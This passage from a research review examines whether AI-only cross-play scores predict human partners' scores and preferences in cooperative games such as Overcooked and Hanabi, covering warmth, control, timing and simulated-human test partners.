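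Jha and colleagues found a different mismatch. They recruited 80 people, 40 for Counter Circuit and 40 for Coordination Ring, and asked them the same seven questions that Zhang and colleagues later used. In same-algorithm cross-play, averaged over the five standard kitchens, a version of CEC with extra practice in the test kitchen scored highest and plain CEC came second. When paired with people, E3T scored highest, followed by both versions of CEC, which beat Fictitious Co-Play and ordinary self-play training. But people rated the two CEC versions best, and they rated the one with extra practice significantly higher than E3T.

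In that study, the agents with the best cross-play scores were the ones people liked best, but people scored highest with a different agent. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC agents gave way to their human partners and so collided with them less, even when this lowered the score. Cross-play scores could not have revealed this, because a team's score does not show who gave way to whom. The researchers also tested CEC with agents from other algorithms, in case separately trained CEC agents had simply learned the same habits. They describe its performance on the standard kitchens as on a par with older methods that train with a varied group of partners, a weaker result than its clear lead in same-algorithm cross-play.

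E3T did better with people than its cross-play rank suggested in Jha and colleagues' study. The same was true in Kang and colleagues' study, if the delivery counts are a fair guide. E3T's training partner makes random moves part of the time, which may prepare it for people who press the wrong key or change their minds. Well-trained AI partners seldom do either, so this preparation would do little to raise E3T's cross-play score. Nobody has tested this explanation with people.

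### Why first place is weak evidence

The agreement over first place is unlikely to be luck, but it could result from selective publication. Kang and colleagues tested seven methods with people, Zhang and colleagues six, and Yang and colleagues three. If the rankings with people were random, the chance that the cross-play winner would come first in all three studies would be 1/7 × 1/6 × 1/3, or less than 1%. This calculation assumes that the results would have been published whichever method won. In all three papers the winner is the researchers' own new method, and a method that fails with people is harder to publish. If such papers stay unpublished, the published studies will agree over first place even if cross-play predicts nothing.

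Researchers do publish some unfavourable results. For example, Jha and colleagues reported that E3T beat their own method in games with people. A study announced in advance would be better evidence. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes plans for one, which would test cross-play rankings directly with 100 participants and four types of agent. The paper calls cross-play "the field's standard proxy for teaming performance" but notes that researchers rarely run such tests.

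Researchers also tend to put more work into their own method than into the methods they compare it with. Kang and colleagues tuned their method, state blocking, separately for each kitchen using cross-play scores, but ran the older methods largely with their published settings. In Asymmetric Advantages, where the two cooks can work almost independently, ordinary self-play training scored 499 in cross-play and MEP scored 64. MEP scored only 40 there when paired with a copy of itself, so it had barely learned to cook. An agent that weak will do badly with any partner, and in a study full of such agents, almost any two measures of competence will agree.

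How well a method performs relative to others can also vary between papers. CEC beat Fictitious Co-Play in Jha and colleagues' cross-play tests, but Fictitious Co-Play beat CEC in four of the five kitchens when Kang and colleagues trained both. Jha and colleagues trained every method for 3 billion steps. Kang and colleagues trained CEC for 3 billion steps and Fictitious Co-Play for only 30 million, yet still got the opposite result. A method's ranking therefore depends partly on how well the team making the comparison got each method to work.

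Agents that fail completely also inflate the agreement, as the random player did in the 2025 Hanabi study. Jha and colleagues included agents that had trained in only one kitchen and put them in a different one. These agents were almost useless, and people found them the most frustrating.

Some studies with people also leave out strong competing methods. Zhang and colleagues did not include E3T, although it had outscored CEC with people the year before. Yang and colleagues tested E3T with AI partners, where it had the lowest average of seven methods, but they asked people to play only with the three highest scorers, PIP, GOAT and GAMMA. Their study therefore could not have shown whether E3T does better with people than with AI partners. The 30-person study in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) likewise compared a new method only with MEP and GAMMA.

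The human tests also cover few kitchens. Jha and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each used two, and Wang and colleagues used one. The methods rank differently in different kitchens. In Kang and colleagues' cross-play results, ordinary self-play training ranks first of seven methods in Asymmetric Advantages and last in Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. A cross-play average over five kitchens could therefore disagree with human scores from two of them, even if the cross-play scores predicted the human result in each kitchen perfectly. Agreement could also depend on which two kitchens the researchers picked.

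In these studies, one unusually good or bad training run is less likely to determine how people judge a method than in the Hanabi experiments. Kang and colleagues drew each method's agents from five training runs, and Zhang and colleagues drew theirs from eight.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Part of the contrast between the two games may come from who ran the experiments and what they reported. When the designers of Other-Play tested it in Hanabi, it also came first in both cross-play and human-AI score. The unfavourable Hanabi results come mainly from Siu and colleagues, who compared two agents in 2021 and eight agents, built by several research groups, in 2025. Nobody has run a study like the 2025 one in Overcooked. Where Overcooked papers report enough to compare full rankings, the rankings do not clearly agree better than they do in Hanabi.

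There is also reason to expect a real difference between the games. An Overcooked player can see at once what a partner is doing, such as carrying an onion to a pot, while a Hanabi player sees only a hint or a discard and has to work out the reason for it. If people can read an agent's actions directly, they can adjust to its habits during the game and are less likely to find it baffling.

Yang and colleagues' experiment is relevant to this explanation because their cooks are often out of each other's sight. The method with the best AI-only score still came first with people, so the two rankings can apparently agree on first place even when players can't always see their partners. But the researchers did not run the human study with a full view for comparison, and with only three agents, the same method would come first in both rankings a third of the time by chance.

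A related explanation is that Overcooked depends less than Hanabi on signals with an agreed meaning. Gessler and colleagues' tests with AI partners support this, because practice in unfamiliar situations removed much of the failure that occurred when separately trained agents played together. Overcooked agents still form some conventions. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that some of their CEC agents went clockwise around Coordination Ring and others anticlockwise. A person can see which way a cook is going and follow it, but a Hanabi player can't tell from the table that a "red" hint means "play your newest card". Whether people adapt more easily to visible conventions is untested.

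The third explanation is that Overcooked agents differ more in skill than Hanabi agents. In Kang and colleagues' tests, cross-play scores in Coordination Ring ranged from 41 to 316. Among the seven non-random Hanabi agents in the 2025 study, self-play scores ranged only from 20.7 to 24.2, and between-algorithm cross-play scores from 6.2 to 16.4. A rough measure can separate a good agent from one that gets in its partner's way, but it may fail to separate several good agents.

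The existing results fit this explanation fairly well. Cross-play results matched results with people on state blocking, which was far ahead of the other methods, but not on the order of the rest. In Wang and colleagues' study, three agents had nearly equal scores with AI partners despite a large difference in their results with people. However, these patterns come from data that researchers collected for other purposes. A proper test would compare a group of agents with similar scores to a group with widely different scores in the same game.

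Players' previous experience may also affect how they receive an AI partner. In Hanabi, much of the hostility to Other-Play came from experienced players, who had firm ideas about what a good partner does. Only seven of Wang and colleagues' 36 participants had played the commercial Overcooked game, so most had no established way of playing that an agent could go against. Zhang and colleagues asked participants about their previous experience but did not report whether experienced players ranked the six methods differently.

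## What shapes people's ratings besides the score

In 2021, Siu and colleagues found that people clearly preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, but detected no difference in team score between the two agents. Something besides the score must therefore affect how people receive an agent. Other researchers have since looked for it by changing how an agent treats its partner, how fast it acts and how much control the person has over it.

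### Warmth and competence

Social psychologists have found that people quickly judge a stranger on warmth (whether the stranger's aims fit their own) and competence (how well the stranger can achieve those aims). *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested whether these judgements predict which AI agents people prefer.

In the game Coins, a person and an agent share a small room where coins of two colours appear at random. Each player has a colour. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Their combined score is highest when each collects only their own colour, but each gains in the short run by taking every coin. In Hanabi and Overcooked, partners share every point, so neither can gain while the other loses.

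McKee and colleagues used self-play training to produce agents with the reward

$$U=r_{\text{own}}\cos\theta+r_{\text{partner}}\sin\theta$$

where *r* is the number of points each player earns. With θ = 0°, only the agent's own points count, and the agent learns to take every coin. With θ = 45°, both players' points count equally, and the agent learns to leave its partner's coins alone. The researchers tested a steady version of each agent and a "trembling" version, which made a random move half of the time and so played less competently. That gave them four agents for three studies:

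| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| **Points** | Original rules | 2 points added to every outcome, so nobody loses points | Same as Study 2 |
| **Games** | 12, with all four agents | 12, with all four agents | One with a single agent, then one more |
| **Preference** | Stated on a five-point scale after every two games | Stated on a five-point scale after every two games | A real choice to play the last game with the same agent or alone |

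After each game with an agent, except the last one in Study 3, participants rated how "warm", "well-intentioned", "competent" and "intelligent" the agent was on five-point scales. The researchers combined the first two answers into a warmth rating and the last two into a competence rating, then compared how well these ratings and the score predicted preferences. The score is the participant's own points, which in Coins can be high while the partner's are low. Participants earned money for their points but could not see a running total.

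The results are odds ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. An odds ratio above 1 means people preferred agents with more of the quality, and one below 1 means they preferred agents with less of it.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warmth, per rating point** | 2.23 (2.08–2.40) | 2.63 (2.42–2.89) | 2.10 (1.69–2.65) |
| **Competence, per rating point** | 0.78 (0.73–0.84) | 0.81 (0.76–0.88) | Not significant |
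| **Own score, per point** | 1.12 (1.11–1.13) | 1.06 (1.06–1.07) | 1.06 (1.03–1.08) |
| **Warmth, per standard deviation** | 3.02 (2.54–3.60) | 5.56 (4.74–6.74) | 2.27 (1.65–3.16) |
| **Competence, per standard deviation** | 0.85 (0.75–0.96) | 0.80 (0.70–0.91) | Not significant |
| **Own score, per standard deviation** | 2.13 (1.82–2.50) | 1.50 (1.31–1.71) | 1.47 (1.09–1.98) |

In Study 3, for example, each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of playing with the agent again by 2.10, so someone who was equally likely to stay or leave would become 68% likely to stay. In the first two studies, the ratios describe movement along the preference scale. If an agent seemed one point warmer than its rival in Study 1, the predicted answer would move from the middle of the scale to 69% of the way towards the warmer agent.

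The per-point figures understate the score's importance, because scores can differ by many points and ratings by only a few. In Study 1, a ten-point lead in score multiplied the odds by 1.12¹⁰, or about 3.1. The last three rows give a fairer comparison because they come from models that include all three predictors at once and measure each in standard deviations. Warmth had the largest effect in every study, but the score still had a significant effect of its own.

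The researchers were surprised that competence had a negative effect. A likely reason for this effect is that a selfish agent that plays well takes more of its partner's coins. People preferred the trembling selfish agent to the steady one, which fits this explanation. The effect also disappeared in Study 3, so it is weak evidence that people dislike competent partners in general.

The effect of warmth is hard to separate from liking, because participants rated an agent's warmth shortly before saying whether they preferred it, and both answers may partly reflect the same opinion. The researchers also controlled whether agents were prosocial or selfish, and people preferred the prosocial ones. But selfish agents also lowered their partners' scores, so people may have disliked them partly for the lost points. One participant wrote of a selfish agent: "Very aggressive play-style. Almost felt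 like he was taunting me."

Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, varied warmth and competence in a trust game with 400 US residents. Participants trusted AI partners less than human ones, especially when the partners were low in warmth. This makes it more likely that warmth itself matters, although trusting a partner differs from enjoying a game with one.

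### Agents that take over the work

People can also resent a partner that shares their goal. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a game in which a person and an agent chase moving targets worth up to 15 points each and try to maximize their combined score. Each participant played with two of five rule-based agents, once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15. After each pair of three-minute rounds, participants rated both agents and chose the one they preferred.

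All five agents used the same planning program, with small changes:

| Agent | Behaviour | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignorant** | Plans the best route for itself and ignores the person's plans | 20% | 23% |
| **Omit** | Leaves alone any target the person is about to reach | 65% | 62% |
| **Divide** | Like Omit, but stays in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
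| **Delay** | Like Omit, but pauses for as long as the person usually does | 50% | 54% |
| **Bottom-Feeder** | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

With few targets, human-AI teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent, narrowly ahead of Omit, but people liked Ignorant least.

Mayer and colleagues found that people preferred agents whose individual scores were close to their own, and that they minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, people also avoided agents that "stole" targets they had already clicked on. The researchers conclude that the two players' scores did not drive preferences, but their evidence for this is weak. The Bayes factors for the scores were between 0.8 and 1.4, and values this close to 1 mean that the data fit about equally well with or without an effect.

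Game measures, including scores and steals, correctly predicted 62% of participants' choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants' own ratings correctly predicted 81% to 84%. Much of that advantage is unsurprising, since people gave the ratings immediately before they chose.

### High scores with little cooperation

A team can also score well because the person does most of the adapting. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, developed a way to count how often Overcooked partners actually build on each other's work. They list what must be true before each action and what the action changes. Two actions by different players are interdependent if the first makes the second possible:

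$$\text{add}(a_j^{t})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{t+k})$$

Here *add* is the set of facts that player *j*'s action at time *t* makes true, and *pre* is the set of facts that must be true for player *i*'s action *k* steps later. If one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, the pair of actions counts. It is *constructive* if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks have not simply passed it back and forth.

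The researchers paired 36 students, five of them in a pilot, with four agents in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Counter Circuit, each cook can make soup alone, but passing onions across the middle counter is faster. The agents were trained with Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, HSP and COLE, another method that uses a varied group of training partners. The "ignored" columns show the share of the person's attempted passes that the agent did not take up.

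| Agent | Score, Counter Circuit | Constructive exchanges | Ignored | Score, Forced Coordination | Constructive exchanges | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COLE** | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| **MEP** | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| **HSP** | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, the score correlated strongly with the number of constructive exchanges (0.81), as expected when nobody can deliver a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the correlation was only 0.19. COLE teams there scored more than three times as much as Fictitious Co-Play teams but made only about one more exchange per game.

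A low number of exchanges does not prove bad teamwork, because two cooks who work separately and keep out of each other's way may be cooperating sensibly. This measure does not count that kind of cooperation. Some of the "attempts" may also have been people putting down an onion to free their hands.

The participants were mildly positive. In Counter Circuit, they gave an average of 3.33 out of 5 to the statement that their partner responded to their attempts to work together, and 3.31 to the statement that it tried to work with them. Both averages are significantly above the neutral 3, although the test treats 169 ratings from a few dozen people as independent. Biswas and colleagues see these ratings as showing a weakness of questionnaires, because people perceived cooperation that the game records did not show. But people's perception is what matters for predicting how they will receive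 a partner. The researchers did not report whether people gave higher ratings after rounds with more exchanges, so their study shows that a score can hide a lack of cooperation, but it does not show that people mind that lack.

Another experiment suggests that people notice when an agent takes account of them. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers in a kitchen game with an agent based on a language model. One version of the agent also inferred the person's intentions from their actions and messages and adjusted its behaviour. This had no significant effect on the team's score, but people understood that version better and felt better understood by it.

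### Control over the partner

In the second experiment of McDonald and Gonzalez, the agent stayed the same and only the person's control over it changed. The researchers had trained one Overcooked agent to respond to settings that encourage or discourage particular jobs. The 116 participants each played in two kitchens, with three rounds under each of three conditions:

- **Hidden:** the settings were random, and the person could not see them.
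- **Fixed:** the settings were random, but the screen displayed them.
- **Controllable:** the person chose whether to encourage, discourage or leave neutral two jobs, putting onions in the pot and delivering dishes.

After every round, participants rated the partner on a 21-step scale. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than in the hidden condition, after adjusting for the score, the kitchen and the settings. The last row shows the effect of each extra dish the team delivered.

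| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed settings** | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| **Controllable settings** | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| **Each extra dish** | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

When participants could see the partner's settings, they rated it more predictable but not detectably more effective or enjoyable. Choosing the settings raised the ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment, each by slightly more than an extra dish would have. In the tenth round in each kitchen, participants could choose their partner, and most chose the controllable one. They earned a bonus for every dish, so this choice is better evidence than a stated preference.

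McDonald and Gonzalez did not report whether teams scored higher when people had control. The table does not show this either, because it compares rounds with similar scores, and they held the score constant only in the statistical analysis. Some evidence suggests that people would give up points for a partner they could anticipate. In three of the five kitchens, participants tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better on average. This fits a wish for predictability, but participants had no list of average scores and may not have known which settings worked best.

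People also gave lower ratings when the partner seemed not to follow its settings. Their ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment fell further if they had chosen those settings themselves.

### Timing

AI agents can act many times faster than people, and agents that train only with their own copies get used to partners that are equally fast. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026), in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, tested how much this matters by running one self-play-trained Overcooked agent at two speeds. In the first study, 91 people played with it at its native speed, one action per frame. In the second, 85 others played with it after the researchers had spaced out its actions to match the timing of human players. Both groups played 20 rounds. The researchers compared them with 62 pairs of people and with pairs of the agent's own copies, using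 the ratio

$$\hat p=\frac{X_{\text{human-AI}}}{\max(X_{\text{human-human}},\,X_{\text{AI-AI}})}$$

where *X* is the average number of soups delivered. A value above 1 would mean that mixed teams beat both kinds of uniform team.

At the agent's native speed, mixed teams of one person and one agent delivered 13% as many soups as pairs of copies of the agent. At human speed, they delivered 75% as many. But most of that increase may have come from the AI pairs delivering fewer soups when slowed down, which removed their advantage over human pairs. Roessling and colleagues conclude that slowing the agent did not improve the mixed teams' overall results. In both studies, mixed teams delivered fewer soups than either pairs of people or pairs of copies.

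The division of labour did change with the agent's speed. At native speed, people did more of every job the researchers counted than the agent did. At human speed, the agent concentrated more on onions, while people did more of the plating and delivery. Participants also rated their partner in a questionnaire, but the researchers have not reported the ratings, so the study provides no evidence on whether people liked the slower agent more.

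The targets game does provide some, because Delay differed from Omit only in its human-like pauses. With few targets, participants earned more points themselves with Delay than with any other agent, yet 77% preferred Omit when they had to choose between it and Delay. With many targets, 65% preferred Omit. Only about 29 participants compared each pair of agents, so the second figure could be due to chance, but neither suggests that people like an agent better for acting at human speed. Omit already kept out of the person's way, so adding pauses may have made the agent look slow without making it more considerate. Roessling and colleagues' agent had no rule for keeping out of the way, so slowing it might affect ratings differently.

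### How much the score still matters

The score still matters. In McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment, preferences followed the average scores. In the burrito-making study by Yang and colleagues, 66 people averaged 476 points with PIP, 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA. Of these people, 48 ranked PIP first overall, ten ranked GAMMA first and eight ranked GOAT first, so the small difference in score between GOAT and GAMMA did not predict which one more people would favour.

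Winning can also change how people see a partner. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won their game with an AI teammate rated their trust in it 3.36 on average, compared with 2.44 among those who lost or drew. The study covered only 21 games, but it illustrates how ratings of warmth, trust and perceived effectiveness may all depend partly on the score.

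Several of the strongest effects also come from comparisons in which the score could have little influence on ratings. McDonald and Gonzalez used one agent in all three conditions, and Mayer and colleagues used five versions of one program. When two partners are about equally good, people have to choose on some other basis. These experiments are well suited to identifying that basis, but they do not show how many points people would give up for it. Ignorant's narrow lead over Omit was not enough to make people accept being pushed aside, but a lead of 100 points might have been.

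### What an AI-only test could detect

Some of these properties affect scores in games between AI agents. Under the original rules of Coins, a coin of the taker's own colour is worth 1 point to the team, and a coin of the partner's colour is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Two selfish agents take both kinds equally often, so their combined score stays near zero, while prosocial agents score well above it. A self-play score would therefore have correctly predicted that people prefer the prosocial agents.

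The same score would probably have failed to predict which of the two selfish agents people preferred. In Study 2, the two kinds of coin are worth 5 and 3 points to the team, or 4 on average, so a pair that collects more coins scores higher. The steady selfish agents collect more than the trembling ones and would have higher self-play scores, but people preferred the trembling agent.

Self-play can also hide a problem because both partners are identical. Two copies of Ignorant would steal from each other equally often and earn similar scores, so the inequality that people disliked would not appear. The agent in Roessling and colleagues' experiments follows the same policy at both speeds, but a self-play score at native speed does not measure what happens when its partner is slower. In both cases, a researcher could pair the agent with a slowed-down program and record each partner's share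 of the work.

Biswas and colleagues ran such a test by pairing their agents with a scripted cook that kept placing onions on the middle counter of Counter Circuit. MEP ignored 76% of these offers, COLE ignored 89%, and the other two agents ignored all of them. The agents later ignored most of people's offers in that kitchen too. Ordinary self-play games also revealed a difference that the scores did not. COLE and HSP both scored 120 with their own copies, but COLE's copies made 10.2 constructive exchanges per game and HSP's made only 1.8. With people, COLE scored 76 and HSP scored 41. Two agents are too few to show that exchanges predict results with people, but counting exchanges takes little extra work once the games have been played.

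| Property | What AI-only games could measure | What requires people |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking the partner's coins or targets** | How often the agent does it to a slower or more generous partner | How much people resent it |
| **Unequal work** | Each partner's share when one is slower | Whether people want an equal share |
| **Speed** | How many points the team loses when one partner slows down | Whether people prefer a slower agent |
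| **Passing ingredients** | How often the agent uses what a scripted partner offers | Whether people notice and care |
| **Control** | Whether the agent follows its settings | How much people value choosing them |
| **Warmth and feeling understood** | Behaviour that may create the impression | The impression itself |

Control is the clearest case where AI-only games are not enough to predict people's ratings. Letting a person see the agent's settings doesn't change how the agent plays with those settings, so its score with AI partners cannot change.

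For the other properties, AI-only games can measure the behaviour but not whether people will like it, which can depend on the task. With few targets, people chose Bottom-Feeder in 67% of its pairings, more often than any other agent. With many targets, they chose it in 44%. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people welcome a partner that leaves them the valuable targets when targets are scarce, but see it as wasting its time when there are plenty.

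## Simulated humans as test partners

If ordinary AI partners play too differently from people, researchers can score agents with simulated humans, which are programs built to play more like people. Like any other program, a simulated human can play many games without tiring. Researchers have built them by training programs to copy recorded human games, by training such a copy further while keeping its play close to human play, and by giving agents human limits on reaction time and perception. They have often checked whether simulated humans move like people, but seldom whether agents that score well with them also score well with real people.

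### Copying recorded games

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem. A model looks at positions from recorded games and learns to give a high probability to the move that the person made in each one. Training minimizes

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where *s*ₜ is a recorded position, *a*ₜ is the person's move, π is the probability that the model gives to that move, and *N* is the number of recorded moves. A move to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one to which it gave 0.5 adds 0.69.

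Carroll and colleagues used this method in 2019 to build the simulated humans that many later Overcooked papers adopted. They recorded pairs of people recruited online and dropped games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could manage alone. That left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They split the games at random into two halves and trained a clone on each, so that an agent could train with one clone and be tested with the other. Because they had so little data, they gave the model 64 hand-picked features of each position, such as where the nearest onion was. The clones still got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so they made any clone that had stood still for three steps move at random.

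Two tests measured how closely the clones resembled people. When paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in three of the five kitchens, but much lower in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The clones also predicted people's moves in games with AI agents better than agents trained through self-play did.

A clone learns only from positions that people reached, so one mistake can take it to a position unlike any in the recordings, where its next move is little better than a guess. This well-known weakness is especially serious in Hanabi, because three mistakes end the game.

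### Practice that stays close to human play

Dizdarević and colleagues tried to fix this weakness for their Hanabi challenge, which lets researchers test an agent in 1,000 games with simulated humans that the organizers keep private. They started with 147,621 games from the website hanab.live, of which 101,096 had two players and 46,525 had three. They trained clones on these games and then had each clone practise with its own copies for 5 billion steps. The practice minimized

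$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{score}}+\lambda\sum_a \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}$$

averaged over positions. The first term falls as the agent learns to score more points. The second is zero if the new agent gives every move the same probability as the original clone, and it becomes large if the agent abandons moves that the clone often makes. The weight λ was between 0.1 and 0.3.

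Practice nearly eliminated the games in which the team lost all its lives and scored zero:

| Simulated human | Self-play score | Gain over its clone | Zero-score games, clone | Zero-score games, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-player, first** | 22.55 | 3.0 | 11.42% | 0.10% |
| **Two-player, second** | 22.97 | 4.0 | 17.70% | 0.04% |
| **Three-player, first** | 20.88 | 15.7 | 75.82% | 0.34% |
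| **Three-player, second** | 21.21 | 13.9 | 66.02% | 0.20% |

Scores stayed similar when the simulated humans played with each other instead of with copies of themselves. On the challenge's leaderboard, they average 22.76 points in the two-player game and 20.86 in the three-player game.

To check that practice had not replaced human conventions with private ones, the researchers teamed the simulated humans with the original clones. One three-player clone scored 7.19 with its own copies but 18.92 with two simulated humans. An agent that had practised without the second term scored 3.99 with its own copies and only 6.93 with two simulated humans. The two-player simulated humans predicted 63% of the moves in human games kept out of training, compared with 66% and 71% for their clones. The simulated humans gave a hint on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, close to the 47% in the human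 games.

The first check is partly circular, because each simulated human began as a clone trained on the same games. But together the checks are good evidence that these agents play like regulars on hanab.live. Those regulars all follow one documented family of conventions, which most of the people in the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues would not have known. The recordings also contain no zero scores, so they include no examples of people losing all their lives.

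A partner this skilled can make an agent look better than it will be with most people. Both agents in the 2022 piKL3 study, for example, scored much higher with their simulated humans than with people playing with them for the first time.

### Human limits without human recordings

In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Ash Simmons, George De Ath and Richard Everson gave agents some of people's physical limits and let them learn the best play possible within those limits, rather than copying people. Their game is a version of Lunar Lander, in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. In the team version, one partner controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters.

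The simulated humans first learn to fly alone. On average, each sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, and its inputs take another 60 to 80 milliseconds to reach the controls. After an input it has to wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before starting another, and every press lasts at least 80 milliseconds. The delays vary at random and are occasionally long. Each simulated human also misses changes in speed smaller than roughly 7% to 11% and changes in tilt smaller than roughly 4.5% to 8%, although slow changes add up until they cross the threshold. All 45 simulated humans have their own delays and thresholds.

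To check the result, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people from their department and its wider circle, all new to the game, play ten solo rounds each. They compared these people with the 45 constrained agents and with 45 unconstrained ones on 22 features, such as how long each press lasted and how fast the craft was moving at the end. They summarized the differences as an energy distance:

$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

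*X* and *X′* are two random players from one group, and *Y* and *Y′* are two from the other. The formula takes the typical difference between the groups and subtracts the differences within each group, so it is zero only if the groups play identically.

The distance from people's play was 4.12 for the constrained agents and 7.41 for the unconstrained agents. Random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart, with a 95% range of 0.57 to 3.03. The limits therefore made the agents play more like people, but the agents still differed from people more than one group of people differed from another.

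The constrained agents matched people best on side-thruster presses, with 73% overlap, while the unconstrained agents had no overlap with people. Main-engine presses averaged 562 milliseconds for people, 353 for constrained agents and 98 for unconstrained ones. But on five features, the limits made the agents *less* like people. People and unconstrained agents left both controls alone about 45% of the time, and constrained agents only 31%. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the constrained agents took 131, slightly less than the unconstrained agents' 146. Human slowness evidently involves more than the delays the researchers modelled. The pilot covered only solo play, so it could not show whether the agents respond to a partner as people do.

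The researchers then trained agents to control the main engine alongside four kinds of partner and tested each agent with new partners of all four kinds. Their published averages and differences imply these rewards per game:

| The agent trained with | Reward with constrained partners | Average reward with the three other kinds of partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Constrained partners** | 203.4 | 266.6 |
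| **A population of learning agents** | 192.9 | 271.2 |
| **Saved agents of varied skill (Fictitious Co-Play)** | 182.6 | 265.1 |
| **One partner that learned alongside it** | 173.5 | 245.8 |

Only the agents trained with constrained partners did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner than with their own kind, but this is less impressive because constrained partners were the hardest for every agent. The agents rank in the same order in both columns, except that the top two change places, and the researchers could not statistically separate those two when they were paired with constrained partners. Their planned human study may therefore be unable to show which kind of partner better predicts people's results.

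### Do simulated humans predict results with people?

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the most direct comparison between simulated humans and other AI partners. In the experiment, 145 people played Overcooked with agents from seven training methods in two kitchens. For five of the methods, the researchers compared the ranking by human-AI score with the rankings from three AI-only tests. One test used clones of people, and another used agents from ordinary self-play training.

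The third used partners that the researchers designed without any human data. They trained each partner with extra rewards or penalties for certain acts, such as picking up a dish, and trained a second agent to be its ideal partner. They then selected partners whose ideal partners behaved as differently from one another as possible. An agent's result is its score as a share of the ideal partner's score.

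Wang and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation,

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods. All the tests, and the games with people, put ordinary self-play training last, so the table also shows the correlations without it.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring, without self-play training | Counter Circuit, without self-play training |
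|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clones of people** | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **Self-play-trained agents** | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 |
| **Designed partners** | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The clones did better than the self-play-trained partners in both kitchens, but five methods are too few to be sure of the difference. A random ranking of five would reach a correlation of 0.60 or more about one time in six. The designed partners did at least as well as the clones, which suggests that a varied set of AI partners may matter more than partners that copy people. However, the test with designed partners also used a different scoring method, which may explain part of the result. The CooT study, by a different group, also used partners with unusual preferences. Its AI-only test ranked HSP first in Coordination Ring, although people scored lowest with it.

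The participants also ranked the agents, and their rankings generally agreed with the scores. This is weak evidence of a link between scores and how people receive an agent, because participants were told to rank the agents "according to their performance" and could see the score on the screen. Wang and colleagues did not report how well the AI-only tests predicted these rankings.

Carroll and colleagues made a less complete comparison in 2019. They had 60 people play with one of three kinds of agent, and the agent trained with a clone did best overall. It had also done best with the test clone, but its lead was smaller with people. The clone test probably favoured this agent because its training clone was made in the same way as the test clone, from games by the same group of people.

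Kang and colleagues found that state blocking led in every kitchen, both with people and with clones. In cross-play, ordinary self-play training led in Asymmetric Advantages, but only by 6 points, which is too small a gap to count as a failure of cross-play. Agreement about the winner, here or in Zhang and colleagues' tests of CECP, cannot show which test is better.

In Hanabi, the simulated humans of Dizdarević and colleagues averaged 21.04 points with level 4 of off-belief learning and 13.91 with Other-Play. This ranking matches people's scores and ratings in the 2025 study, whereas between-algorithm cross-play had favoured Other-Play. But this is only one pair of methods, and self-play and same-algorithm cross-play had also ranked it correctly. Dizdarević and colleagues write that final validation of their simulated humans requires games with real people, which they leave to future work.

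So there is some reason to prefer clones to a poorly chosen pool of AI partners for predicting human-AI scores, but no good evidence yet that clones predict them better than a well-chosen pool.

### Why a copy of human moves has no opinion

Even a clone that copied people's moves perfectly would provide only a score. It outputs a probability for each possible move, and the recordings it learns from do not include what the players thought of their partners. A researcher could train a second model to predict ratings from game records, but would first need ratings from people who had played with many different agents. That model might still mispredict the ratings of a new agent that annoyed people in a new way.

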